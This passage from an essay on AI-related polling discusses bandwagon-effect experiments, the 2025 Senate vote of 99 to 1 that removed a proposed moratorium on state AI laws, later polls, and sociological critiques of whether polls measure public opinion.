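Polls also compete with phone calls from constituents for influence over legislators. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen such calls changed how legislators voted. Callers select themselves, as respondents to an open poll do, so legislators can be swayed by a sample that careful pollsters would reject.

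### Whether a majority attracts more people

Publishing a poll might also change the opinions it measures, if people join what they believe to be the majority. Researchers call this a bandwagon effect. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, tested it on 234 members of YouGov's opt-in panel. Participants gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that they would vote for each of three policies in a referendum. After some unrelated questions, they saw a random number between 20 and 80 for each policy, presented as the percentage of Americans who supported it according to the best available polls. They then reported their own support again, and learned the true figures at the end.

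The table shows how much a person's own support rose, on average, when the reported public support was 80% instead of 20%.

| Policy | Rise in own support (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| More free trade agreements | 13.5 | 8.4 |
| Fewer troops in Afghanistan | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Public financing of elections | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| All three together | 8.1 | 4.4 |

Only free trade showed a clear effect on its own. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest this is because opinion on trade didn't follow party lines, many people had no firm view, and few knew what the majority thought. That is plausible, but the 10-point difference between trade and public financing could be due to chance.

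They have better evidence that people with weak opinions move more. In their model, the rise for a given person is

rise = 18.8 − 0.38 × d

where *d* is the distance between the person's initial support and 50. Someone who starts at 50 moves by about 19 points, while someone who starts at 0 or 100 hardly moves at all.

The parties largely agree about losing control of AI, and many people have never thought about it. Both features seem to have mattered for trade. Suppose a campaign group publicises a figure of 84% when a better question would have produced 64%. If the effect is the same for AI as for trade, the extra 20 points would raise support among people who see the figure by only about 2.7 points on average, and by about 6 points among those who start at 50. Rothschild and Malhotra measured opinions only once, immediately after people had read the number, so the effect might fade. But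 people see some poll results many times, which might sustain it.

Other experiments have found mixed evidence for the effect. Toff (2018), in *Exploring the effects of polls on public opinion*, found further evidence that news reports of majority opinion can reinforce it under some conditions. But in an experiment described in LSE's *The problem of feedback loops* (2018), people who saw a poll held much the same opinions as people who didn't. The one hint of a bandwagon effect was on vaccination, where people who changed their estimate of what others thought also tended to move towards the majority. But the researchers didn't choose at random who would change their estimate, and those people may have been easier to persuade in general.

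A bandwagon effect could even work against campaigners who warn of extinction. Respondents to a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey tended to overestimate how many other people thought extinction was likely within ten years. If people follow the majority, learning the true figure would make them less worried.

### The Senate's vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Bailey (2025), a researcher at the Institute for Family Studies, wrote that the ban failed "after serious popular backlash".

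The defeat of the moratorium on AI regulation matched public opinion. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* reports a YouGov survey of 763 2024 voters, of whom 55% opposed the moratorium, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. A University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in April found that 58% of Americans wanted strict government regulation of AI and 56% worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, the political scientists who ran the poll, wrote that lawmakers were "aligned" with the majority, whatever their motives. This claim is more careful than Bailey's, because lawmakers can agree with the public without having been influenced by it.

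Opponents of the ban used polls, though not prominently. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) announced a survey a week after the House vote. More than two dozen House Democrats cited it in a June 12 letter to Senate leaders, but only in a footnote. The footnote was attached to the word "voters" in a list of opponents that also included attorneys general, state legislators and over 140 advocacy groups. Most of the letter was about broadband funding and Senate rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes a passage on deepfake pornography from the Institute for Family Studies' article about its poll, but leaves out the percentages.

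The ban's leading opponents in the Senate gave other reasons in public. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, held a press conference with two state attorneys general on June 18. They talked about fraud, deepfakes, children, rents and Tennessee's law against imitating musicians' voices. Nobody mentioned a poll or the danger of losing control of AI (transcript: Senate Commerce Committee, *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium*, 2025). In a floor speech two weeks earlier, the Democrat Ed Markey accused Republicans of choosing "Big Tech" over families and argued that the ban broke the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions that don't affect the federal budget out of this kind of bill (excerpts: Senator Markey's office, *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation*, 2025).

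That rule helped defeat the ban. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the committee, tied the ban to broadband and AI grants so that it would count as a budget measure. Campaign groups then warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, not just of $500 million in new money. This gave even states with no strong view on AI a financial reason to object. Opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*.

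The margin also exaggerates how much the Senate disliked the ban. Shortly before the vote, Blackburn had agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws. Campaign groups attacked the wording, and she withdrew, saying it could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Cruz then voted to remove his own provision, so the 99 included at least one supporter of the ban, and other supporters may have voted the same way because they expected to lose. According to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept backing it, and he blamed "outside interests".

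Cruz had reason to exaggerate how close he had come. But public opinion can't have changed much in the few days between the deal and its collapse, so it doesn't explain the timing. It may have mattered indirectly, since governors and attorneys general face voters too, and the polls gave them no reason to fear that opposing the ban would lose them support. Senators could also have read the polls without quoting them. The record shows that organised opponents, the broadband money and one senator's change of mind all mattered, but it doesn't show how much the polls added. There is even less evidence that fear of losing control of AI decided the vote.

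### The same majority after July 2025

That November, Republicans considered attaching a similar measure to a military spending bill. Bailey reports that 57% of respondents in a new poll opposed it and fewer than a fifth supported it, almost the same as in June. Demand Progress used its own poll to press the Democratic leaders in Congress, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer. Common Dreams quotes the group's policy director as saying that Democratic and independent voters "overwhelmingly" wanted them to fight. Jeffries had avoided taking a position, saying the question hadn't reached the leadership.

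Congress left out the ban on state AI laws, but in December President Trump signed an executive order against such laws that kept much of the ban's aim. Public opinion had barely changed since June. Senator Markey introduced a bill to block the order, according to his office's *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Executive Order*. Trump has less reason than a senator to worry about polls, because he cannot run again and needs nobody else's vote to sign an order.

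Pollsters have also tried to convince politicians that they could lose their seats over AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* calls support for the fastest possible AI development "a political loser" for Republicans, because Trump voters in Republican states said they would favour candidates who regulate AI companies and turn against those who do not. But in a survey question about one policy, the candidates differ only on that policy. On a real ballot, the candidate who would regulate AI may be a Democrat whom a Trump voter opposes on taxes, abortion and immigration.

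The November 2026 midterms are poor evidence for or against the prediction because AI was only of middling importance to voters. AI could still have decided some close races, where a few votes can change the result. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar districts where candidates took different positions on AI, or show randomly chosen voters a candidate's position and see whether their choice changes.

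### Do polls measure public opinion or help to make it?

Sociologists have questioned for decades whether polls measure public opinion. The American sociologist Herbert Blumer argued in 1948 that pollsters treat society as a collection of separate individuals whose views all count equally. He thought that groups form the opinion that affects government as they argue, bargain and put pressure on officials, and that some people have far more influence in this process than others. He accepted polls as a way to predict elections, because each person's vote counts equally.

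The Senate vote fits Blumer's description well. Senators heard from governors, attorneys general, unions and churches. A poll would have been a poor guide to that pressure, because it would have given a governor the same weight as someone who had never heard of the ban.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu went further in a 1972 lecture, "Public opinion does not exist". He said pollsters assume that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions are worth the same, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He thought the questions mostly reflect the concerns of whoever pays for the poll, and that the resulting percentage makes the sponsor's position look legitimate.

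The dispute is partly about what "public opinion" means. *The Psychology of Public Opinion*, a research review, quotes the political scientist Susan Herbst calling it "one of the most widely used yet least understood constructs". It can mean the sum of individual opinions, the majority's view or a general consensus, and some writers regard it as a fiction that politicians and the media use for their own ends. In the 1990s Herbst interviewed staff in the Illinois legislature and found that many relied on interest groups and news coverage to learn what the public thought, and had little faith in polls. If aides in Congress think the same way, a poll will influence them mainly when an organised group or a newspaper draws their attention to it.

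Sidney Verba, another political scientist, gave the best-known reply in the mid-1990s. He argued that people who write to politicians, donate and join groups tend to be richer and better educated than everyone else, whereas a good survey gives everyone the same chance of being heard. Broockman and Skovron's results support him, since politicians who rely on the people who contact them seem to misjudge their constituents. Blumer may be right about how influence works, but Verba can answer that polls should correct that inequality.

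Verba's reply applies to people who have an opinion but don't organise, and applies less well to those who have no opinion until a pollster asks for one. Many people must be in the second group when the subject is control of future AI systems, since few raise it unprompted. If a pollster asks them whether the risk is "serious", the sponsor has supplied both the subject and the adjective, which is what Bourdieu complained about in polls generally.

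His criticism applies to some AI questions more than others. Most people have little basis for estimating the chance that AI will cause extinction within 50 years, so a pollster who insists on an estimate will collect many guesses. But people know whether they trust technology companies and whether they would accept slower progress in return for safety tests, because they can draw on values and experience they had long before the interview.

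A "not sure" option also helps, but only if the pollster reports how many people chose it. The Institute for Family Studies offered one in its poll on the Senate's ban, but its "3 to 1" headline left out the 27% who were unsure, a larger group than the ban's supporters.
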